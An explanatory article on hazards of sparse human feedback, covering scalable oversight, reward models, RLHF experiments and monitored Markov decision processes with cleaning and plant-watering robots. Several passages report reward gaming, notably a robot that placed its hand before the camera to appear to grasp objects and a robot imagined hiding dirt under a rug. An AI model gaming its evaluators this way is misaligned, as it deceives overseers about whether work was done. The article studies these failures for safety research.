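# Hazards of sparse human feedback in autonomous systems

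## A correct objective that is too costly to check often

Human feedback is sparse when the designers of an automated system can judge its behaviour but lack the time or money to do so often. The system may act thousands of times between checks. It has to extrapolate from the few cases people have judged to the many they haven't, and its errors can destroy property, mislead people or injure them. The problem occurs in robots, self-driving cars and the language models behind chat assistants, even when the designers are right about what the system is for.

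*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its standard definition. It sorted accidents with machine-learning systems by where things went wrong. In some, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In others, the objective is right but the system learns badly from poor data. In a third group, the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but doing so often is too expensive. Harm then comes from "bad extrapolations from limited samples". The paper called the search for remedies to this third problem scalable oversight.

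"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away things that probably belong to nobody, such as a candy wrapper, and put aside things that someone may want back, such as a phone. It could settle most cases by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything. But asking about every object on the floor would bother them more than the mess would, so the robot has to do the right thing while rarely asking.

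The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the term for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating some behaviour at all. Only cost matters in the phone example, since anyone can recognise their own phone. Cost may also become a problem sooner. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before experts can no longer understand the output.

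### Labels, rewards and stand-ins

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, as a careful human evaluation would score it. For the cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues describe it as how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. A *label* is one human judgement of one piece of behaviour, such as a score out of ten, a choice between two cleaned desks, or a "yes, that phone was mine". A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, here whether to bin an object, put it aside or leave it. Engineers often produce the policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards.

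Nobody will inspect an office for hours after each pass of the mop, so training has to use a signal that is quicker to obtain. A signal that stands in for the true objective is called a *proxy*. Visible dirt on the floor and the look on the user's face are both proxies, and both can miss things that a long inspection would penalise, such as a broken vase behind a desk. A *reward model* is a proxy that engineers train instead of writing by hand. It learns from labels, often comparisons between two outputs, to predict how a person would score behaviour that nobody has checked. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes its main uses with language models, which are to supply the reward during reinforcement learning or to rank a batch of candidate answers so that the system returns the top one.

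If everything the office workers have so far labelled as rubbish was small and shiny, a robot might bin a phone because it is small and shiny too. The robot has then *overgeneralised*, meaning that it has applied a pattern from labelled situations to unlabelled ones where the pattern does not hold. *Over-optimisation* happens when training keeps raising the proxy's score past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Language models show early signs of this. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained models to summarise text, the summaries became too short if the reward model scored factual accuracy and too wordy if it scored summary quality.

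### Learning when most episodes have no reward

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying a simplified version of the problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the software can see its reward throughout each episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, such as cleaning an office. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward for only a small fraction of episodes, or of the moments within them, but the experimenter still evaluates its performance on all of them. A simple approach is to ignore the episodes where the software can't see the reward, but learning is then generally very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if the software could see the reward for every episode.

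Episodes without a reward label are worth keeping because they still record what followed each action. A cleaning robot can learn from them that a wet mop leaves streaks on glass, and needs labels only to learn how much people mind the streaks. It can also train a reward predictor on the labelled episodes and use it to estimate rewards for the rest, giving these estimates less weight than human judgements.

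Which episodes come with a reward matters as much as how many do. In the random form of the problem, those episodes are picked at random. If a robot cleans 1,000 rooms in a month, two of which have a phone on the floor, and an inspector examines ten rooms at random, the chance that the inspector reaches either phone is about 2 per cent. In the active form, the software can send a *query*, a request for a human judgement, on whichever episode would teach it most, though some versions penalise each query. It could then ask about an unusual object instead of another wrapper. Amodei and colleagues found the active form more interesting, and it probably is, but it depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and a robot whose predictor confidently scores phones as rubbish will not ask about them.

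The suggested experiments were modest. One was to balance a pole on a cart with a reward on only a random 10 per cent of episodes. Another was to learn Atari video games from a small number of direct reward signals, using the on-screen score as a proxy for the rest.

That screen display illustrates the most important part of the proposal for safety, which is learning proxies together with the conditions under which they hold. A cleaning robot might begin with detailed evaluations, then learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts them well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts them nearly as well with almost no effort. But visible dirt is a reliable measure of cleanliness only while nobody sweeps dirt under a rug. Amodei and colleagues expected such a robot to avoid hiding messes, because hiding one breaks the correspondence between the user's reaction and the real reward.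 That argument holds only if an inspector lifted the rug often enough during training for the robot to learn from it, which may not happen if labels are too scarce.

They also sketched ways to train a system with fewer human judgements of individual actions. People could supply facts about the system's decisions in aggregate, or rules that each generate many rough labels. Alternatively, a top-level program could learn from rare rewards while assigning lower-level programs smaller tasks, each with its own frequent artificial reward. The lower-level programs might then pursue their artificial rewards at the expense of the real goal, a concern they raised only in a footnote.

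### Three ways to run short of labels

The simplest kind of shortage is having too few labels. Ten judgements are not enough to determine a policy for an office with hundreds of kinds of object, and what the system learns from them depends heavily on luck. More labels of the same kind will help.

Adding labels helps much less when they come from too few kinds of situation. *Coverage* is how well the labelled situations represent those in which the system will act, and it is the central concept in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), which analyses how language models learn from human preferences. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a problem in which the reward is available only in a small set of settings, but the policy has to succeed in a larger set where it is unavailable. Further labels from the small set may not improve the policy's performance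 in the larger one at all. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, finds that even a reward model that fits every labelled example perfectly generalises incorrectly to examples unlike them.

Annotation habits can make coverage worse. According to *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), people with a limited budget often annotate demonstrations first, because these show the most informative behaviour. One method in that paper then assigns a reward of zero to every step in the unlabelled data. This requires no further annotation, but it mislabels any good steps in that data.

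Labels can also be numerous and varied and still carry little information. A yes or no conveys at most one bit, however long the person spent inspecting the room, while a person who writes a report can identify which object went in the wrong bin. Bodkin and colleagues may have found a similar loss of information in software review. They examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. Among changes with no detectable AI involvement (leaving out accounts that submit code in bulk), the share that received a formal human review held at roughly 80 per cent. However, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the early-2024 rate, and to 36 per cent for changes with detectable AI use. Bodkin and colleagues call this only suggestive of reduced attention, and newer code may need fewer comments.

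Testing a reward model on more data like its training data will not reveal gaps in what that data covers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On one summarisation task, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they performed almost equally well by that measure. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 newly generated summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

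Engineers use *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among models trained on the same labels, as a sign of uncertainty. They can average the models' predictions, distrust them in cases where the models disagree, and perhaps send those cases to a person. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging and similar methods made training more robust but did not remove errors common to all the models.

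*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why disagreement among reward models can be a poor guide to their error. Suppose each of J models has error c + u, where c is shared by all the models, u is specific to each, and these parts are independent. The error of the averaged score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, but the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c. For five models with Var(u) = 1 and no shared error, disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of the average is 0.2. If Var(u) is instead 0.1 and Var(c) is 1, disagreement falls to 0.08, a tenth of its previous value, while the error variance rises about fivefold to 1.02. The shared error cannot be detected from the models' scores alone without an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing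 queries by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random for language reward models.

### Neighbouring problems

A wrongly written objective fails no matter how much data there is. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success correlates with how fast it uses up supplies, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. Missing labels would not be the cause of this failure, and better learning would only make the robot waste the bleach sooner.

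When the environment changes, the objective may be right and the labels plentiful, but the labels describe the old environment. A robot that learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors could do a lot of harm with them in an office. When feedback is sparse, the troublesome situations may have been present all along, in episodes that people lacked the resources to inspect. The two problems overlap, because labels from too few kinds of situation lead to the same confident errors as a change of environment, and a well-timed query would help with either.

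A closely related problem is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define as a system competently pursuing an undesired goal although its specification was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin was nearly always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Its reward was correct and always available, but training included too few levels where the two goals required different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this experimental unidentifiability, meaning that the behaviour seen so far is optimal under several reward functions that would require different behaviour elsewhere.

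*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) makes a different distinction, between misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line in need of maintenance. The binned phone is also a mistake in this sense. Sparse labels could contribute to misalignment too, and the paper treats choosing which tasks to get oversight on as a research problem in its own right.

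### Whether a reward model is just a wrong objective

One objection is that this problem doesn't need its own category, because once engineers train a policy against a reward model, the reward model is the objective. On this view, if the reward model gives a high score for throwing away a phone, the system has a wrong objective, and the case belongs in the same category as the bleach example. Amodei and colleagues partly agree. They count scalable oversight "to a lesser extent" among the problems of wrong objective functions, and they include learned rewards among those a system can exploit.

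"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The cleaning robot's error of throwing away phones should not meet that criterion. If the designer asks the office workers about a few hundred phones and retrains the reward model, it should stop giving a high score for binning them, although she has changed neither what she wants nor whom she asks. A reward based on how much bleach the robot uses involves no labels, so she would have to rewrite it. This difference in remedy seems reason enough to keep sparse feedback as a separate category from a wrong objective. After a real failure, engineers can also label more cases like the one that went wrong, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes.

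But this reply holds only if the labels are the right ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models can generalise badly from correctly labelled data, and that many different reward models can fit the same feedback even with infinite data. No number of labels about wrappers would settle how to treat phones. The same paper notes that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. If the workers inspect the office as carefully as they can and approve of a fresh-smelling solvent that damages their lungs, further inspections will only confirm the error, and the objection is correct about that case. But if they gave full marks after glancing at the floor while a phone lay in the bin, the system still lacks a label from someone who has looked in the bin.

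## A simulated robot trained on 900 human comparisons

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons that one person made in less than an hour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose the backflip because anyone can recognise one but it is unclear how to write a reward for it. Nobody can demonstrate one in a one-legged body either. Earlier researchers had trained software on human ratings and rankings, but only on much simpler tasks.

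OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of the same project, adds that the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience while it learned. The person compared 900 pairs of clips, and each clip lasted about 1.5 seconds. That is about 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 per cent of the robot's experience, and a reward model had to score the rest.

### From two clips to a reward

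At first, the policy moves the robot at random. From time to time, the software shows a person two short clips of the robot's behaviour. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The software drops pairs that get a "can't tell" and adjusts the reward model to fit the other answers it has so far. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase the model's predicted reward, and the software takes new clips from the resulting behaviour. These processes all run at the same time.

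A comparison doesn't come with a number, so the method needs a rule that links predicted rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards at every moment of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

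P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Suppose the robot begins to rotate in clip A and hops on the spot in clip B. The reward model assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to three moments in A, so R(A) is 2.0, and rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to three moments in B, so R(B) is 1.0. The formula then predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

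People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.71. This allowance matters much more when the clips' sums are far apart. If the sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen, and choosing it by mistake adds a penalty of 10. With the allowance, the chance is about 5 per cent and the penalty is 3.

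The software chooses its queries by ensemble disagreement. It trains three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averages their normalised predictions to get the reward for the policy. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, and picks those on which the three models' predictions vary most. If the models give clip A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is likely to be picked. If all three give 0.5, the software skips the pair because the predictions don't vary, even though each model predicts a close call. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues specify that the candidates come from the policy's latest behaviour.

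Labelling also slows as training goes on. For the standard robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the initial random policy. The labelling rate fell to half its starting value after two million frames and to a quarter after six million. On Atari video games, the reward model was trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would have enough influence on it.

### Results against the real reward

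A backflip has no official score, so the evidence for that result is a video. To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues also ran it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that have a real reward, and hid that reward from the software. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the software could have learned from the ending that falling was bad. They then compared training on human labels with training on synthetic labels calculated from the real reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that had full access to that reward.

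With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels were 50% to 100% as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task, but they did better than synthetic labels with a robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

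The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. Training on only 3,300 synthetic labels came close to training on the real reward in Pong and BeamRider, but synthetic labels never matched the real reward in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game. With human labels, the method never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But it beat the algorithm it was compared with on the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

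Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with human labels needed between half an hour and five hours of work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They reported that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about 0.55 per cent. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a figure of around 0.1 per cent, but adds that even several hundred to several thousand comparisons would be too many for real-world problems.

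These results are good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. The researchers themselves provided the labels for the backflip and for two of the eight robot tasks, and they knew what the system needed to learn.

### Why early labels go stale

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. One version, which collected all its labels at the beginning of training, performed poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

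This version differed from the others mainly in that an untrained policy had produced all its clips. Human error can't explain this result, because the ablations used synthetic labels that followed the real reward. A shortage of labels doesn't explain it well either, since the paper's appendix lists 5,000 labels for what appears to be this version on Atari, against 5,500 for the others.

A paddle that moves at random presumably misses most balls and seldom wins a point. Clips of its play would mostly teach the reward model that missing is bad, which is enough to train a policy that returns the ball. But once the policy can do that, the game consists of long rallies that hardly appear in the labelled clips, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues describe how, when feedback stops early, the reward model can predict too much reward in situations it has no labels for, and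 the policy then learns to seek those situations out. If labelling had continued, someone could have compared a clip of an endless rally with a clip of a winning shot.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels from the early policy may not be enough if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Such a model fits those preferences best where it has labels, which in this case is on the early policy's behavior.

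A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose that a person's true reward for a robot moving at speed x is 4x − x², which is highest at a speed of 2, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. For simplicity, let it learn from scores instead of comparisons. If the early policy moves at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is 3x + 1/6, which is never wrong by more than a sixth in that range. But the line keeps rising, so training makes the robot go faster. At a speed of 4, the predicted reward is about 12.2 and the true reward is 0. A million more labels at speeds between 0 and 1 would give the same line. Labels at speeds between 3 and 5 would give one that slopes steeply downwards, and the robot would slow down. (This is over-optimisation, which a later case measures in language models.)

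Ackermann and colleagues propose making the old labels more useful by weighting them. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce each of the two outputs in a comparison, that comparison counts nine times as much. This requires no new labels, and it improved the final policy in their experiments on summarisation and chatbots. But the weights make the estimates noisier, and weighting can only amplify comparisons that someone has already made. The Pong agent would probably have gained little, since the early clips contained few long rallies, if any.

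The more direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current behavior. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on a small language model over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. They used a much larger reward model in place of human evaluators. In the first round, the larger model's score for the answers fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance.

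This was true even of reward models trained only on the latest round's labels. These models had no more labels than the first round's model, so the improvement seems to come at least partly from which policy the labels described. Training on the labels from every round worked even better, but the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that a policy that had already gone wrong was hard to rescue with a better reward model, and that restarting from the original policy in each round was safer.

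*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a trade-off in how often to collect new labels: replacing labels too soon wastes information they still contain, while waiting too long lets the policy move to where the reward model is unreliable. New labels may also come too late if the policy has stopped producing varied behaviour, because people then have little to choose between.

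### Choosing clips by disagreement

The method chose the queries on which its three models disagreed most, but the ablations don't support the idea that this reduced the number of comparisons it needed. When Christiano and colleagues chose queries at random instead, they found that choosing by disagreement had made performance worse in some tasks. They called disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally, the software would choose the query whose answer would help it most, but they left that to future work. One possible reason for the poor results is that the models may disagree most about rare events, such as an odd fall, that hardly affect how the policy should behave.

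*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, more favourable result from training a language model with about nine billion parameters on comparisons between its answers. The baseline collected all its labels on answers from the initial model. The best method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generated 16 answers and collected a label for the pair on which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the baseline's performance with 200,000.

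It often chose sensible pairs. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the ensemble disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would reveal almost nothing. It disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral".

However, only part of that tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs by disagreement, because a version that used fresh labels but chose its pairs at random also did much better than the baseline. The comparisons came from a reward model trained on human feedback, and the same model judged the final results, so the experiment can't show that people would have preferred the answers. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but they extrapolate from runs with at most about 200,000.

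Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable. Earlier methods that updated continuously had collapsed after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

All these improvements depend on the evaluator being able to see what matters. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

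The main problem seems to have been the camera view. If a hand in front of the object looks the same as a hand around it, people will score both equally, however many clips they compare. Ten thousand labels from that camera would have reinforced the equal scores, and because hovering is easier than gripping, training would still have favored it. Greater care by the raters would not have helped much, unlike in the later case of ChatGPT users who gave quick ratings. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image to make depth easier to judge, and does not mention collecting more labels.

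Christiano and colleagues had encountered a milder form of the same limitation in the robot tasks. The original rewards penalised large forces at the joints, but nobody can see those forces in a clip, so the team removed the penalty before making comparisons.

A shortage of labels may still have contributed to the false grasp. OpenAI does not report the number of comparisons or the results with and without the lines, and a few unlabelled clips may have shown the gap between hand and object. Engineers could check by showing evaluators the same clips from a second camera. If the evaluators changed their answers, the first view had misled them. If they had already spotted the false grasps from the first camera, but the reward model still scored those grasps highly, it would need more labels of that kind.

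## A plant-watering robot that is scored in only half the room

A simulated robot learned to water houseplants in a room where it received scores only in the left half. In the right half it watered ordinary plants about as well, but it also watered cacti, which it should have left dry. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, built the room to study how a reward model extrapolates to places that nobody scores. Their motivating example was a household robot whose owner is often out and where a moisture sensor for every pot would cost too much. Unlike the backflipping robot, for which someone could always have labelled more clips, this robot never receives scores in the right half, however long it trains.

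### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the software sees its reward after every step.

A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor, which determines whether the robot sees the reward. The monitor could be a homeowner who comes and goes, or a sensor that covers part of a room. It has its own states (the owner is in or out) and sometimes its own actions and penalties (the robot can call the owner, but this annoys them). At each step the robot sees either the true reward or a blank. It aims to maximise the total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus any monitoring penalties.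 *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves. The robot stops seeing rewards, but its task doesn't change, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

Hidden rewards cause a different problem from rare ones. In a game with rare rewards, the software observes every reward, but most of them are zero. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent can observe a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything untested is good. Such an algorithm goes to the nearer coin, observes no value, and so never lowers its estimate of that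 coin. It keeps collecting that coin and never pushes the button. To learn that the large coin is better, it would have to take an action that appears only to reduce its reward.

Sometimes the robot has no way to see its scores on the right side of the room. Suppose one reward function gives +1 for watering a dry plant anywhere, and another gives +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The robot will see the same scores under both, so it can't learn from experience whether to water the plants on the right. A monitored process like this is *unsolvable*, meaning that no single policy is best under all the reward functions that fit what the robot could ever see.

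Kazemipour and colleagues handle unsolvable cases by having the agent assume the worst about every reward that stays hidden. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. It takes the gold, even if the chest is on the left. This rule is safe but can give up a lot of reward. In the half-scored room, the robot would stay out of the right half because it would assume the lowest possible reward for every action there, even standing still. The rule also doesn't account for a plant on the right looking just like one on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks so that this resemblance would influence the robot's behavior.

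### Paying 0.2 for a score

The room is a ten-by-ten grid of squares with eight plants in random positions. At each step the robot moves, stays where it is or waters its square. It gets +1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Plants dry out at random, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The robot's view is centred on itself, so a plant beside it looks much the same wherever the robot stands.

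In the simplest version, the robot could turn on a monitor at any step to see its reward, but each step with the monitor on subtracted 0.2 from its total. The best policy is to water properly and leave the monitor off, but the robot has to use the monitor for a while to learn how to water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared ways of handling the steps with no visible reward. When a reward model filled in the missing rewards with predictions, the robot soon stopped using the monitor and kept watering well. When they replaced each missing reward with zero, the robot kept turning on the monitor at every step. Watering a dry plant then appeared to earn 0.8 with the monitor on and nothing with it off, although it really earned 1 with it off. When they discarded the steps with no visible reward, the robot learned to turn on the monitor only when it watered.

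So the reward model let the robot keep using old labels after it had stopped requesting new ones, as the designers intended. (A later case covers when a query is worth making.) But after about six million steps, the robot's reward fell and it began requesting labels again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn, which can happen over long training, but they call this evidence preliminary.

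### Ordinary plants in the unscored half

In the half-room experiment, the robot could not ask for scores. It saw every reward in the left half and none in the right, and the reward model trained only on steps from the left. Averaged over ten runs, the robot earned almost as much reward in the right half as in the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small gap to the walls, which make some views on one side unlike any on the other.

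The robot's policy is near-optimal, even though the problem is formally unsolvable because nothing the robot saw ruled out a world in which the plants on the right should stay dry. The network treated similar squares similarly, which was correct in the room the researchers had built. If they had built a room where the plants on the right should stay dry, the same training would have produced the same policy, and the robot would have lost a point each time it watered one of those plants when it was dry. The policy's success therefore depends on a fact about the room that no label from the left half could confirm.

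### Cacti that the robot had never seen scored

The next room had four ordinary plants in each half and four cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus scored −1. The robot could tell the two apart, because its view encoded an ordinary plant as (1, 1, 0), a cactus as (0, 1, 1) and bare floor as (0, 0, 0). It still watered the cacti at a similar rate to the plants. This is a pure case of overgeneralisation, because the labels were accurate and plentiful but none was for a cactus.

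A toy version of the reward model makes the error easier to see. Let it predict the reward for watering a dry plant with code (x, y, z) as

−0.2 + ax + by + cz.

The floor fixes the constant at −0.2. An ordinary plant earns +1, so a + b must equal 1.2. Nothing in the left half has a 1 as its third digit, so the labels don't determine c. If training starts with all three weights at zero, it will split the 1.2 evenly between a and b and leave c at zero, giving a = b = 0.6 and c = 0. The predicted reward for a cactus is then −0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = +0.4, so watering it looks worthwhile. The weights a = 1.2, b = 0 and c = −0.8 would fit the left half just as well, and they give a cactus its true reward of −1.

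Mohammedalamen and Bowling's network is far more complicated than this toy model, and it also receives the dryness of each plant. But its labels leave the same gap, because they can't be used to tell which part of an ordinary plant's code makes it worth watering. The gap would have remained after another million steps in the left half. In the toy model, scoring one cactus is enough to close it, because that adds the missing equation b + c = −0.8.

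### A garden with unfamiliar plants

In the last room, the "botanical garden", the researchers put cacti in both halves, so the robot now saw what happened when it watered one. The right half also held four unfamiliar plants. Three digits allow eight codes, and floor, plants and cacti use three, so the unfamiliar plants took their codes from the other five.

The robot watered these five types at very different rates. It watered the plant with code (1, 0, 0) an average of 4.01 times an episode, compared with 3.28 times for ordinary plants in the scored half and 4.13 for those in the unscored half. It watered (1, 1, 1) 0.10 times an episode and (0, 1, 0) 0.01 times, and never watered (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 1).

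Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out that (1, 0, 0) is the exact inverse of the cactus code, which may make it look like a "super-plant". The toy model shows how this could happen. The scored half now gives only two equations for three unknowns, a + b = 1.2 from the plants and b + c = −0.8 from the cacti. The model can therefore fit that half perfectly with any value of b, the weight of the digit that plants and cacti share. The predicted reward for (1, 0, 0) is −0.2 + a, which equals 1 − b. If training makes b negative because cacti have that digit, the unfamiliar plant gets a higher predicted reward than an ordinary one, since it lacks the digit. If b is greater than 1, watering the unfamiliar plant looks harmful.

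Neural-network training often favours small weights. The smallest weights that satisfy both equations give b a value of about 0.13 and predictions of 0.87 for (1, 0, 0), 0.07 for (1, 1, 1), −0.07 for both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and −1.13 for (0, 0, 1). The robot favoured them in nearly this order, although these weights would put (1, 0, 0) slightly below an ordinary plant.

The figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval over 30 runs of 0.81 to 8.02. The interval for ordinary plants in the scored half is only 3.00 to 3.56. The most likely reason is that b, or whatever corresponds to it in the real network, differed from run to run. Some robots presumably watered the unfamiliar plant heavily and others hardly at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the robot waters this plant without any label to justify it, but weak evidence that it waters it more than an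 ordinary one.

### Planning for the worst of several reward models

The remedy uses this variation between runs. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues developed it in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) for tasks where the rewards are visible during training and the software then encounters something new. Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted it to the garden.

They first trained 500 reward models on the scored half, each from different random starting weights. The planning software then uses a method called k-of-N. It draws N of these models, ten in this case, and calculates how much reward the robot's current policy would earn under each. It keeps the k models that give the lowest totals and adjusts the policy slightly to earn more under those. Then it draws another ten and repeats, for 50 rounds. With k = N, the software plans for the average of all the models and isn't cautious at all. With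 k = 1 and N = 10, it plans for the model that gives the lowest reward in each draw of ten.

For example, three models with b equal to −0.5, 0.3 and 1.5 all fit the scored half. They predict rewards of 1.5, 0.7 and −0.5 for watering the unfamiliar plant, while standing still earns 0. A robot that plans for the average expects about 0.57 from watering, so it waters. A robot that plans for the worst of the three expects −0.5, so it stands still. A 2-of-3 robot averages the two lowest predictions, gets 0.1, and waters. All three models predict exactly 1 for watering an ordinary dry plant, so even the most cautious robot still waters those, without being told which plants are unfamiliar.

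This example simplifies an important detail. The actual method ranks the models by the policy's total reward, so the model that gives the lowest total may still assign a fairly high reward for one particular plant.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling report these average numbers of waterings per episode:

| Type of plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
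| Ordinary, unscored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most cautious robot watered the (1, 0, 0) plant 0.75 times an episode, about a fifth as often as the robot with one reward model. However, most of that drop also appears in the 10-of-10 column, where the robot plans for the plain average. Averaging many models makes it less likely that one extreme value of b will decide the policy. The 10-of-10 robot also uses a different planning algorithm from the robot with one reward model, and it watered ordinary plants much more. The change from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 is probably the fairest measure of the effect of caution itself, and it cut watering of the unfamiliar plant by 39 per cent.

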